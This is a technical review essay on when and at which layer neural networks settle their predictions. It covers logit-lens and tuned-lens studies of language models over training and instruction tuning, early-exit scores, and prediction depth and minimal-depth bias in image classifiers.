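The step-by-step account fits two-hop questions better than longer ones. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. For two-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, on average the first intermediate entity became readable at the subject at layer 4.6, and the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 10.1. For four-hop questions the order reversed, and the final answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the intermediate entity at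 layer 5.6.

Liu and colleagues think the early layers recall likely answers by association, and attention in later layers picks out the right one. An answer readable at layer 4 hasn't necessarily settled there, since the measure records only when it first appears. In Llama 3 8B, disturbing the early layers at the last tokens had much less effect than disturbing them at the subject, but in the weaker GPT-J it had more. Early recall may therefore be partly a shortcut that weaker models rely on.

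Experiments with models trained from scratch give firmer evidence that problems with more reasoning steps, or hops, require more layers. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on questions with two, three and four hops. The number of layers required grew linearly with the number of hops, while the training data required grew exponentially.

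For this to influence ordinary training, a token has to compute things that only later tokens will use. The loss can encourage that, because the gradient from a later token's prediction passes back through attention to earlier tokens. According to *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), models the size of GPT-2 do little of this computation, but larger models do more.

When tokens prepare results for later ones, the cross-entropy loss itself favors producing those results early, because a late result leads to wrong predictions. But the loss rewards putting the steps in the right order, not putting them in low layers. Networks A and B run the same ten working layers in the same order, so B can complete any chain of steps that A can, twenty layers higher. Intermediate results have to move toward the bottom only when the network has no spare layers, and even then the network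 can produce the final answer in its last layer.

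## How the settling layer moves during language-model training

If training pushed answers toward early layers, a model's later checkpoints should settle answers in earlier layers than its first checkpoints do. The most direct measurement so far suggests the opposite. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that the middle layers of Pythia 12B came to resemble its last layer less as the model trained.

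### Pythia 12B from early checkpoints to the last

Wei and colleagues compare each layer with the last one by cosine similarity,

$$S_l=\frac{h_l\cdot h_L}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert h_L\rVert}.$$

They also make the comparison using logits, which they get by applying the unembedding to each layer, and using the ten top-ranked tokens. At early checkpoints of Pythia 12B, similarity rises roughly linearly from the bottom layer to the top. As training continues, the curve dips below that line, and by the final checkpoint, at step 143,000, similarity stays low throughout the middle layers and rises only near the top. The researchers think the middle layers have specialized in processing meaning, while the selection of the next token has shifted to the last layers.

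They acknowledge that their pretraining evidence comes only from Pythia. The LayerSkip experiments on a 24-layer Llama model give some support, since longer training raised the model's perplexity at layer 12 while lowering it at layer 24.

But the straight line at the start is not a sign of early answers. Suppose again that the embedding has length 1 and that each layer of an untrained network adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream. The cosine similarity between layer $l$ and the last layer is then $\sqrt{(l+1)/(L+1)}$. In a 32-layer network it is 0.52 at layer 8, 0.72 at layer 16 and 0.87 at layer 24, so it rises in nearly a straight line even though the network has learned nothing. Some of the later sag may simply mean that the layers have started to learn.

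Similarity can also fall because the middle layers change format. Massive activations could cause this. They are a few components of the residual stream with values far larger than the rest, often by several orders of magnitude. Gallego-Feliciano (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, found that they develop in Pythia models during training. In finished models they appear only in intermediate layers, according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). If a middle layer held exactly the final vector plus an unrelated component ten times as long, its cosine similarity with the last layer would be only 0.10, even though the answer was complete. Similarity would then plateau at a low level in the middle of the network. However, massive activations occur at particular tokens, so they can explain the plateau in Pythia 12B only if they affect the tokens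 that Wei and colleagues measured.

### A score for early exit

To compare finished models, Wei and colleagues combine similarity with the share of layers that an exit would skip. The early-exit adaptability score, or EAS, is

$$A_l=\tilde S_l^{\,\alpha}\left(\frac{L-l}{L}\right)^{1-\alpha},\qquad \mathrm{EAS}=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}A_l,$$

where $\tilde S_l$ is the similarity rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets how much similarity counts relative to skipped layers. The score uses the similarity between logits, because that had the most effect on early exit in their tests. Take $\alpha = 0.5$ and an exit at layer 16 of 32. If the rescaled similarity there is 0.72, the layer's score is $\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.5} = 0.6$.

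They also ran an oracle, which exits at the first layer whose logits are similar enough to the final layer's. For each model, they looked for the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most about five points.

| Model | MMLU accuracy, full → early exit | Layers skipped, MMLU | GSM8K accuracy, full → early exit | Layers skipped, GSM8K | EAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
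| Llama2-7B | 0.41 → 0.38 | 4.69% | 0.21 → 0.17 | 2.13% | 0.52 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.54 → 0.52 | 0.18% | 0.37 → 0.33 | 0.04% | 0.46 |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.32% | 0.85 → 0.82 | 0.18% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.24 → 0.24 | 0.00% | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.00% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.41 → 0.39 | 0.10% | 0.54 → 0.51 | 0.62% | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 → 0.69 | 7.26% | 0.61 → 0.57 | 4.48% | 0.59 |

Llama2-7B could skip an average of 1.5 of its 32 layers per token on MMLU, while Llama3-8B could skip about one layer every 17 tokens. The oracle behind these figures tests for similar logits rather than the same answer, so an oracle that stops once the top token is right, like the one in the CALM experiments, could skip more.

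Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models are less suited to early exit. This mostly holds in the Llama family, with scores of 0.52 for Llama 2, 0.46 for Llama 3 and 3.1, 0.44 for Llama 3.3 and 0.47 for Llama 4 Scout. In the Qwen family, however, scores rise from 0.36 for Qwen2-7B to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.51 for Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS-20B, also a recent model, has the highest score of all 19. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of a layer's feedforward weights. Wei and colleagues find such models generally less suited to early exit than ordinary ones, but they base this on a comparison of two Qwen3 models, one of each kind, that also differ in size.

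GPT-OSS-20B is also the model that settled latest in Hu's logit-lens measurements. Both results can be true, because a similarity score can be high in a model that settles late. Wei and colleagues note that the model's logits stay similar to the final ones across its layers while its top ten tokens keep changing. For example, if the two leading tokens have logits of 10 and 9 at a middle layer, and 9 and 10 at the end, the answer has changed, but the cosine similarity between these pairs is 0.994.

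The score is also a loose guide to the oracle's savings. Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B score almost the same, yet on MMLU the oracle skips 47 times as many layers in Llama2-7B. This may be partly because the score counts the layers an early exit would skip even when the exit layer holds nothing useful. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a rescaling that turns a cosine of 0 into 0.5, a 32-layer network whose middle layers were unrelated to the last would still score 0.47. A network whose first layer already gave the final logits would score 0.67. The score does respond to training for early exit, though. The LayerSkip version of Llama3-8B scores 0.54, against 0.46 for the original.

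### The unembedding changes too

Training changes the unembedding that the logit lens uses, so readings from step 1,000 and step 143,000 aren't directly comparable. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) works out how much this matters.

The logit of a token $v$ is the dot product of the normalized final vector $h$ with that token's row $w_v$ of the unembedding. With $h'$ and $w'_v$ for their values at a later checkpoint, the logit changes by

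$$h'\cdot w'_v-h\cdot w_v=(h'-h)\cdot w_v+h\cdot(w'_v-w_v)+(h'-h)\cdot(w'_v-w_v).$$

If $h$ goes from (1, 2) to (2, 3) and the unembedding $w_v$ goes from (1, 1) to (1, 2), the logit rises from 3 to 8. Of the 5-point increase, 2 points come from the change in $h$, 2 from the change in $w_v$, and 1 from their interaction. The logits alone don't determine this split.

For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at training step 1,000 scores the incorrect "is" above "are". Applying the unembedding from the end of training to the same final vector scores "are" higher. Across a set of such prompts, replacing the step-1,000 unembedding with the end-of-training one raised accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5%.

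That gain depends on the coordinates. When He and colleagues rotated the final unembedding to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%, not far above chance. So reading every checkpoint with the final unembedding doesn't solve the problem. Their evidence from ordinary text is more robust. The step-1,000 unembedding predicted the next token from step-256 vectors 1.50 nats better than the model's own unembedding (nats are the unit of cross-entropy loss with natural logarithms), and an advantage remained after alignment.

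He and colleagues studied the last layer, but the same drift can move the settling layer. Suppose the choice between "is" and "are" depends on two components of the stream, which are (−1, 0.5) at layer 10 and (−1, 2) from layer 14 to the end, and that these vectors stay the same while the unembedding changes. Early in training, the unembedding uses only the first component and gives −1 at every layer, so the model answers "is" and has settled by layer 10. Later, the unembedding adds the two components and gives −0.5 at layer 10 and 1 from layer 14, so the model's answer changes to "are" and settles at layer 14.

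In the three Pythia models that He and colleagues analyzed, the unembedding reorganized most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. After that, each checkpoint's own unembedding, or a neighbouring checkpoint's, decoded its vectors best. Drift is therefore a serious problem for claims about the first few thousand steps, but it probably doesn't explain the plateau at the end of Pythia 12B's training.

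The speed of the drift depends on the training settings. In an experiment by He and colleagues, three models with 31 million parameters differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding. With a faster unembedding, information in the final vectors showed up in the model's predictions sooner, and early loss was lower. All the runs finished within 0.06 nats of one another in loss. Two training runs can therefore appear to develop at different speeds under the logit lens and still reach about the same final loss.

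### What middle layers learn before the output changes

Körner, Matveev and colleagues followed individual layers much more closely than the public Pythia checkpoints allow. For *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), they trained a 24-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages, saved it 200 times, once every 185 million tokens, and tested it on translating single words. During roughly the first 11 billion tokens, the model learned to copy and often repeated the source word instead of translating it. After that, it began to produce translations that share no tokens with the source word.

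At each layer, the researchers used the logit lens to measure how far the translation was ahead of the copy:

$$m_l=\log p_l(\text{translation})-\log p_l(\text{copy}).$$

A layer that lowers this margin favours copying. The most prominent drops, between layers 7 and 8 and between layers 12 and 13, were in place before translation began and stayed there for the rest of training. The gains for translation were small, spread over most layers and larger nearer the output, and they grew as training went on. In the finished model, the candidates in different languages separated only in the top third of the network, and none of these results resemble an answer moving to earlier layers.

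In a second experiment, which did not use the logit lens, Körner and colleagues replaced layers 10 to 15 of the final model with the same layers from an earlier checkpoint, without further training. With layers from about halfway through training, the combined model already reached 90% of the final accuracy. The middle layers were nearly ready by then, and much of the later improvement came from the layers around them. The model had seen only about 37 billion tokens and was still improving when training stopped, so its layers might have behaved differently later.

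Other measurements also show large changes in the middle of the network. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that Pythia's representations shifted most at middle depth, while the earliest layers changed little after the initial phase. However, *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports a three-phase pattern at all depths. Both studies measure the shape of the representations, not the predictions they contain, so they can't locate the settling layer.

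Low similarity to the last layer doesn't mean that the middle layers hold less information. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia models prompts that paired six names with six tasks, followed by filler and a question about one of the names. They trained linear classifiers to identify the right task from the residual stream. In the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, accuracy at a fixed middle layer rose over training and ended between 65% and 71%, compared with 17% for random guessing. The middle layers of these models therefore gained usable information during training, while those of Pythia 12B grew less like the last layer.

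In Pythia-1.4B, the gap in accuracy between the best layer and the last layer widened at every checkpoint, reaching about 32 points. Ravulapalli and Chadha explain that a model's logits can reveal the correct answer even when the model picks the wrong one, so this gap doesn't show that the final layers discard the answer. For example, a model choosing between two answers might always give the first a logit of 0, and give the second −2 when the first is correct and −1 when the second is correct. It would always pick the first answer, but the second logit would show which answer is correct. When they trained one classifier on the final vectors and another on the logits, they found no clear advantage for the final vectors on the finished model's errors.

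### Instruction tuning

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions, as part of post-training. Wei and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B, intermediate logits aligned with the final logits at a later layer in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version. They suggest that the tuning optimizes the final output directly and so concentrates calibration in the late layers.

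*The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) compares more models, using six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models that include Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, Zhou calculated the KL divergence between the readout's distribution and the model's final distribution. The tuned models stayed further from their final predictions until later in the network than the base models did.

Instruction-tuned models may simply end with more confident predictions, which are further from the predictions at earlier layers. To control for this, Zhou compared only tokens where the two models had similar final confidence, entropy and margin between the top two tokens. The gap between the models in the late layers was still 0.425 nats with the logit lens and 0.762 nats with the tuned lens. The tuned models' top prediction also changed 0.2 more times per token in the remaining layers, a measure that doesn't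 use the final distribution.

Some of the effect comes from the chat format, the markers that set off the user's and the assistant's turns. When both models processed text that the instruction-tuned model had written, the late gap was 1.181 nats with the format and 0.549 without it. These gaps were measured without matching tokens on their final predictions. On text written by the base model, the corresponding gaps were 0.610 and 0.429, but they shrank to 0.025 and 0.012 after matching, with error ranges that include zero. The matching was less exact in that test. Even so, the later settling may depend as much on the kind of text the tuned model produces as on how it processes text in general.

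Zhou then swapped feedforward steps between the base and tuned versions of five models. Putting the tuned model's late steps into the base model increased the late divergence by 0.34 nats, and putting the base model's late steps into the tuned model reduced it by 0.51. Swapping early or middle steps had less effect. In a repeat with other sets of layers, the increase in the base model was only 0.07 nats and no longer distinguishable from zero, but the reduction in the tuned model persisted. In Gemma 3 4B, putting the base model's late steps into the tuned model made its answers sound much less like an assistant's, but accuracy on a small set of reasoning problems did not fall. The tuned model's extra late computation may therefore mostly affect style.

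*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* found much smaller differences. The table below shows its GSM8K results for the two largest Qwen 2.5 models. Each entry is the effective depth by one measure, given as a layer number. The last column is for versions trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek's R1 model.

| Model | Measure of effective depth | Base | Instruction-tuned | R1-trained |
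|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, 48 layers | Cosine similarity | 30 | 32 | 30 |
| 14B, 48 layers | KL divergence | 40 | 41 | 39 |
| 14B, 48 layers | Top-five overlap | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| 32B, 64 layers | Cosine similarity | 46 | 46 | 42 |
| 32B, 64 layers | KL divergence | 57 | 58 | 55 |
| 32B, 64 layers | Top-five overlap | 59 | 60 | 58 |

Instruction tuning raises these values by at most two layers, and the R1 versions' values are the same as the base models' or slightly lower. The measures record only the layer where an average crosses a threshold, so they could miss a change in the last few layers like the one Zhou reports. But these results don't suggest that further training always makes answers settle later. On Curth and colleagues' family stories, full fine-tuning made the answers readable in much earlier layers.

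### A tuned lens for every checkpoint

None of these pretraining studies fits a new tuned lens at each checkpoint, but fitting a separate lens to every model in a comparison is already practical. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) does so for finished models of several sizes. Belrose and colleagues report that a full set of lenses takes less than an hour to train on a machine with eight A40 GPUs, so lenses for all 143 checkpoints of Pythia 12B should take less than six days.

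A tuned lens trained at each checkpoint would learn to translate each middle layer into the coordinates the unembedding uses at that point. If the settling layer rose during training under the logit lens but stayed level under the tuned lens, the rise would have come from a change in the format of the middle layers' representations. If it rose under both, the later layers would probably be adding something that no affine map could get from the earlier ones. A fall under the tuned lens would be the first sign in pretraining that answers settle earlier as training proceeds, as a bias toward early layers predicts.

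The average over all tokens would still be misleading, because the model's answers change during training. Language models first learn how common each word is, then which words tend to follow one another, and only later make wider use of context. A lens can reproduce word frequencies with its constant vector alone, before any layer has run. A model early in training would therefore seem to settle at the bottom of the network, and its settling layer would have to rise as it learned to use context, whether or not training pushes it to settle early.

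A better test would follow tokens for which the model gives the same correct answer at two checkpoints, such as steps 10,000 and 143,000. If those answers settled at layer 20 in the first checkpoint and layer 15 in the second, the model would have learned to reach them in fewer layers. Researchers could repeat the test on the fifty pretraining runs in *PolyPythias* (2025), which vary in random seed and model size, to see whether the shift depends on the run. Most measures in those runs had levelled off by about step 10,000, so a later shift would be harder to attribute to rapid early learning.

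## Image classifiers settle early on the examples they learn early

In Pythia 12B, answers that stopped changing early in training also tended to settle in early layers. This repeats an older finding about image classifiers. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) introduced a measure called prediction depth and compared it with how soon a network learns each image.

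### A vote among thirty neighbours

Prediction depth is the settling layer of an image classifier when the readout is a nearest-neighbour classifier. At each chosen layer, the readout finds the 30 training images whose vectors are closest to the given image's vector and predicts their most common label. Depth is counted from the raw pixels, so an image can have a depth of 0.

ResNet18, a small network with residual connections, has 11 readouts, numbered 0 to 10: the pixels, the first normalization, the eight blocks of layers, and the final softmax. Suppose a photograph shows a bird against a blue sky. Of its 30 nearest neighbours by pixels, 13 are airplanes and 8 are birds, so readout 0 gives "airplane". Readout 4 gives "bird", readout 5 gives "airplane", and readouts 6 to 10 all give "bird". If the network answers "bird", the prediction depth is 6.

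The vote has no weights to train, so unlike a tuned lens it can't learn to find the answer itself. Baldock and colleagues also tried logistic regression, a linear classifier, on VGG16. It separated all the training images after the first convolution, so by that measure almost every training image would settle there. The vote can instead detect settling too late, because it succeeds only when an image lies among others of its class. It can miss an answer that the next layer could extract along a single direction.

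### Three architectures, four datasets

Baldock and colleagues trained ResNet18, VGG16 (a convolutional network without residual connections) and an MLP (a plain network with seven hidden layers). They used four datasets: CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), Fashion MNIST (clothing) and SVHN (house numbers). For each combination of network and dataset, they trained 250 models and held out a different random tenth of the images each time, so they could measure each image's depth both when it was trained on and when it was held out. The networks were not especially accurate. ResNet18 reached 83% on CIFAR10 and 56% on CIFAR100, and the MLP reached only 59% and 29%.

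Average prediction depth in ResNet18 was lowest for Fashion MNIST, followed by SVHN, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which matches how hard the tasks look. Prediction depth was also highly consistent across random seeds. Prediction depths in VGG16 were closer to those in ResNet18 than to those in the MLP, so prediction depth depends on the type of network as well as the image.

Answers that settled early were more often correct, but later layers sometimes changed a correct answer to a wrong one. One comparison used 100 CIFAR10 images that settled late when unseen but early when in the training set. ResNet18's final answer was right 25% of the time, and the vote at layer 4 was right 98%. Choosing images this way favours the vote, because an image in the training set usually settles early only if its neighbours in the early layers share its label.

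### The order of learning

Baldock and colleagues found that, on average, the network's answer stopped changing earlier in training for images with a small prediction depth. This held for all four datasets, all three architectures, and both training and unseen images.

They then trained VGG16 on CIFAR10 with random labels on 40% of the training images. Early in training, the network classified the mislabelled images by their original class, and only later learned the false labels. The finished network showed the same order across its layers. In earlier layers the vote tended to give a mislabelled image its original class, and in later layers it gave the false label.

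The readout, a vote among 30 neighbours, partly explains this. If a picture of a deer has the label "truck", most of the similar pictures around it still have the label "deer". The false label can win the vote only after the network has moved the picture away from the other deer and in among the trucks. By this measure, memorizing an exception takes more layers whether or not training pushes the network to settle answers early.

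### Wider margins at lower depth

Early settling also goes with wider margins. The output margin is the gap between the two highest logits. The input margin is the smallest change to the pixels that would change the answer, which Baldock and colleagues estimate as

$$\gamma \simeq \min_{j\neq i}\frac{|z_i-z_j|}{\lVert\nabla_x(z_i-z_j)\rVert},$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of the predicted class and $x$ is the image. If the gap to the closest rival is 6 and a unit change in the pixels can alter it by at most 3, the estimated margin is 2.

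In 25 VGG16 models trained on CIFAR10, a test image's average depth correlated with the logarithm of its output margin at −0.70 and with the logarithm of its input margin at −0.69. Baldock and colleagues treat a wide margin as a sign that the learned function is simple near that image.

### Removing the reward for confidence

If wide margins and early settling go together, training that doesn't reward wide margins might produce late answers. Cross-entropy does reward them, because it keeps falling as the correct class pulls further ahead. Baldock and colleagues replaced it with a zero-margin hinge loss,

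$$\ell=\sum_{j\neq y}\max(0,\ z_j-z_y),$$

where $y$ is the correct class. (The paper prints the two logits in the opposite order, which would penalize correct answers and contradicts its own description.) This loss is zero as soon as the correct class leads, by however little.

They also changed the optimizer, computing each update from all the training images and using a very small learning rate, because earlier work had linked the noise from small batches and large learning rates to wider margins. An appendix gives results for each change alone and for both together, using VGG16 on 4,096 pictures of horses and deer.

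| Loss | Batch size | Initial learning rate | Accuracy | Average output margin | Classes form clusters only in the last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 256 | 0.004 | 87.6% | 16 | No |
| Cross-entropy | 4,096 (all) | 0.0000064 | 86.7% | 11 | No |
| Zero-margin hinge | 256 | 0.04 | 83.9% | 0.06 | No |
| Zero-margin hinge | 4,096 (all) | 0.000064 | 69.5% | 0.0002 | Yes |

The last row suggests that rewarding confidence encourages early settling, but the third row is evidence against a simple version of that claim. Changing only the loss made the average margin more than 200 times smaller, but the classes still separated before the last layers. Separation was delayed until the last layers only when the optimizer changed too. Batch size and learning rate changed together, so the experiment can't distinguish their effects.

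The network that settled late was also a poor classifier, with an accuracy of 69.5% where guessing would give 50%. In most of its layers, the nearest-neighbour vote was barely more accurate than in an untrained network. The hinge loss may have allowed this, because it is also zero when every class has the same logit, so training can lower the loss without the network learning to tell horses from deer. Late clustering may therefore mean that most layers learned very little. The experiment did not produce a pair like networks A and B, which do equally good work in different layers. Baldock and colleagues caution that many unknowns may contribute to the effect.

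### Different images, or one image over time

Like the Pythia correlations, the link between learning time and depth relies on layer readings from finished networks only. Suppose a network learns image X at step 500 and image Y at step 5,000, and at the end of training X settles at layer 3 and Y at layer 9. The correlation would be the same whether X had settled at layer 3 since step 500, had moved there from layer 8, as a bias toward early layers would predict, or had moved there from layer 1.

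One possible explanation for this pattern doesn't require a preference for early answers. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) compared each layer during training with the layers of the finished network. Its method finds the directions in two layers that are most correlated over a set of images and averages those correlations, so a change of coordinates alone doesn't affect the result. In a convolutional network and a residual network trained on CIFAR10, layers closer to the input generally reached their final form first, except for the very top layers.

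Suppose the first four layers stop changing at step 2,000. The vote at layer 4 depends only on those layers, so it stops changing too. If that vote is wrong for an image at step 2,000, the image can settle on the right answer only in a higher layer, however long training continues. Images learned late in training would settle in higher layers simply because the lower layers had stopped learning.

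Raghu and colleagues used the same pattern to save computation by freezing layers in order, so that layer 3 of a 10-layer network stops training after 30% of the steps. This also seemed to improve accuracy on new images. *AutoFreeze* (2021) found that layers converge in the same order when BERT, a transformer for text, is fine-tuned.

The reason lower layers stop first is less clear. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) describes two conflicting explanations. The loss may vary more smoothly with the weights of lower layers, so these layers converge quickly. Alternatively, the gradients that reach them may vanish as the loss falls, so they stop before they have learned all they could.

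### Prediction depth from epoch to epoch

In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) tracked prediction depth during training. They trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and plotted the distribution of depths at different epochs. An image had no depth while its votes were nearly tied.

After the first epoch, the distribution had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88. The peaks at layers 4 and 40 stayed almost the same size throughout training. The number of images without a depth fell, and the peak at layer 88 grew in proportion.

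Newly learned images seem to have settled late. If training kept moving answers toward early layers, the early peaks should have grown at the expense of the late one. Adding images that settle late can raise the average depth even if the images already settled don't move. If 40 images settle at layer 4, 20 at layer 88 and 40 nowhere, the average among the settled images is 32. Once the last 40 settle at layer 88, the average rises to about 54. But the distributions only show how many images settle at each layer, so moves in opposite directions could cancel out without changing them.

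### Two cues that both give the answer

Murali and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing whether training prefers early answers. They trained ResNet18 on pairs of small pictures, one above the other, in which either picture was enough to identify the class. They then tested it with the top half blanked out. The table gives each half's average prediction depth when the network learned it separately. MNIST contains handwritten digits and KMNIST handwritten Japanese characters.

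| Top half (depth) | Bottom half (depth) | Accuracy with the top half blank |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (6.8) | Fashion MNIST (3.9) | 98.95% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion MNIST (3.9) | 50.75% |
| CIFAR10 (6.8) | KMNIST (5) | 98.30% |
| MNIST (2.2) | KMNIST (5) | 50.48% |
| CIFAR10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.5% |
| KMNIST with a white patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 68.78% |

The network relied on the bottom half and hardly needed the top when the bottom had the lower depth. When the top had the lower depth, accuracy usually fell to about 50%, which is chance. Networks that did learn the bottom half reached at least 98%, so it would have been enough. Among solutions that fit the training data about equally well, training therefore usually produced the one that needed fewer layers. The four runs in the last row varied widely, so that result is less clear.

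Training may favor cues that are quick to learn, regardless of how many layers they need. Once a network has learned the digits, the loss is small and provides little gradient for learning the clothing. An experiment to separate the two explanations would need a cue that requires more layers than the competing cue but is faster to learn.

The data alone can also change prediction depth. When Murali and colleagues added a white patch to KMNIST images, at a different position for each class, the average depth in VGG16 fell from 5.25 to 1.06. The network had learned to rely on the patch, and it classified only about 8% of the original images correctly, compared with about 98% for a network trained without patches.

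### Similar measurements in transformers

Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, applied the same settling rule to TabPFN-3, a transformer that classifies rows of a table by comparing them with labelled rows. The readout is the model's own final step, which gives more weight to the labels of rows with similar vectors, like a softer version of the nearest-neighbour vote. Across 272 datasets, 72.2% of predictions reached their final class early and kept it, and predictions on harder datasets settled later on average.

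The remaining layers still improved accuracy somewhat. On 72 of the datasets, it rose from 82.2% at layer 2 to 85.6% at layer 23, the last layer, even with a readout fitted to each layer. Gong and colleagues studied only the finished model, so they can't say whether predictions had moved during training.

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that features move toward early layers, in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a vector into a few active features, to follow features across the layers and training epochs of image transformers. The layer where a feature was easiest to detect moved toward the input more often than toward the output, mostly early in training. For example, a feature first visible only in deep layers might later become visible in earlier ones.

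But a network may detect a feature such as wheels in an earlier layer than before and still choose between "car" and "truck" at the same layer. Järve and colleagues also found that deeper layers stabilized earlier and more strongly than shallow ones, the reverse of what Raghu and colleagues found in their networks. The freezing explanation rules out answers moving into lower layers late in training, but this could still happen in transformers if their lower layers keep changing.

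Small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks also don't follow the bottom-up order. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that a model's vectors collapse into fewer dimensions before it learns a task, with the largest collapse in the last layers. This happened in all 32 combinations of task and model size.

*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) found that only the first layers of a transformer were active early in its training on an artificial language, when the model used just pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens. As the model learned the language's deeper structure, the second half of the network began to refine the prediction.

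## Classifiers that settle at the same layer however deep they are

If gradient descent pushes networks to settle answers in early layers, adding layers to a network that already has enough should not change the layer where its answers settle. Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022) found this pattern in image classifiers in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth in Deep Neural Networks*. They make the strongest explicit claim so far that training is biased towards low depth.

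### Sorting images by the nearest class centre

Their readout is simpler than the vote among neighbours that defines prediction depth. At each layer, it averages the vectors of all the training images in a class to get the centre of that class. It then assigns every image to the class with the closest centre. With $f_i(x)$ for the vector of image $x$ after layer $i$, and $\mu_{i,c}$ for the centre of class $c$ there,

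$$\hat h_i(x)=\arg\min_c\lVert f_i(x)-\mu_{i,c}\rVert.$$

A layer is separable if this rule gives nearly every training image its label. The effective depth is the lowest separable layer,

$$d^{\epsilon}=\min\{i:\ \mathrm{err}(\hat h_i)\le\epsilon\},$$

where $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of training images the rule gets wrong and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. Prediction depth belongs to a single image, but this number describes a network's handling of its whole training set.

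The rule comes from neural collapse, a state that Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. When training continues after a classifier fits its data, the last hidden layer's vectors for each class contract towards their centre, and the centres move as far apart as possible. The network's answer is then the class whose centre is nearest to the input's vector. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) reports that later work found similar geometry across several of the final layers.

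### Eight layers or more

Galanti and colleagues trained convolutional networks of different depths on CIFAR10, with 400 channels per layer and no residual connections. In every network with eight or more hidden layers, the eighth layer and all later ones classified about 100% of the training images correctly. The paper gives these networks an effective depth of 7, one less than the number of the first layer to do this. In further tests on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR10, effective depth hardly changed as the networks got deeper, whatever the error tolerance.

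A 16-layer network that separates the classes at layer 8 resembles network A. Other weights could fit the training images just as well without separating the classes until layer 15, but training didn't produce them. This is better evidence of a preference than a correlation between learning time and depth is, because the alternative solutions clearly exist.

Language models seem to behave differently. When Csordás and colleagues compared two Qwen models, the deeper one appeared to spread the same computation over more layers. One likely reason is that a language model never predicts its text perfectly, so extra layers can always lower the loss a little. A small classifier can fit all its training images by layer 8, which leaves the layers above almost no errors to correct.

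### The same depth need not be the lowest depth

Galanti and colleagues' minimal depth hypothesis is that for each dataset there is some depth $L_0$ such that networks with at least $L_0$ layers, trained by stochastic gradient descent with weight decay, all end up with the same effective depth. Despite the name, the researchers say that this depth is not necessarily the lowest possible. If some choice of weights could separate CIFAR10 at layer 5 but every trained network did so at layer 8, the hypothesis would hold even though training had not minimized depth.

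Finding the true minimum is computationally hard because it requires searching through all possible weights. The researchers instead estimate it by training several shallower networks and taking the best result. An earlier version of the paper used this kind of comparison to make a stronger claim. In narrow fully connected networks with 8 or 16 hidden layers, collapse began at the fifth layer, and four layers was also the smallest depth at which a separate network could fit more than 99% of the training images. So the deep networks finished about as early as training allowed. But the four-layer minimum was found with the same training procedure, which would miss a three-layer solution that gradient descent never finds.

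### False labels raise the effective depth

Galanti and colleagues also replaced some of the training labels with random ones. In a ten-layer network with 50 channels per layer, trained on MNIST, the effective depth rose from 5 with correct labels to 10 when 2% were corrupted. They read this as a sign that harder tasks need more depth.

The 1% tolerance in this test explains part of the jump from 5 to 10. A layer that still grouped every digit by its true class would mismatch nearly 2% of the training labels, because those labels are false. To count as separable, a layer must therefore have memorized almost half of the false labels. The jump measures where the network memorizes them, and the other 98% of the images may be sorted as early as before. In the wider CIFAR10 networks, with a tolerance of 2%, corrupting 10% or 25% of the labels raised the effective depth only from 5 to 6.

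### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, found a similar division using linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the vectors of one layer. The lower layers, which they call the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. Probe accuracy barely rises in the layers above, which they call the tunnel. The table shows the layer at which a probe reaches 95% or 98% of the network's final accuracy. The CINIC-10 dataset adds shrunken ImageNet pictures to CIFAR-10.

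| Network | Layers | Dataset | 95% of final accuracy | 98% of final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 13 | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG | 19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG | 19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG | 19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
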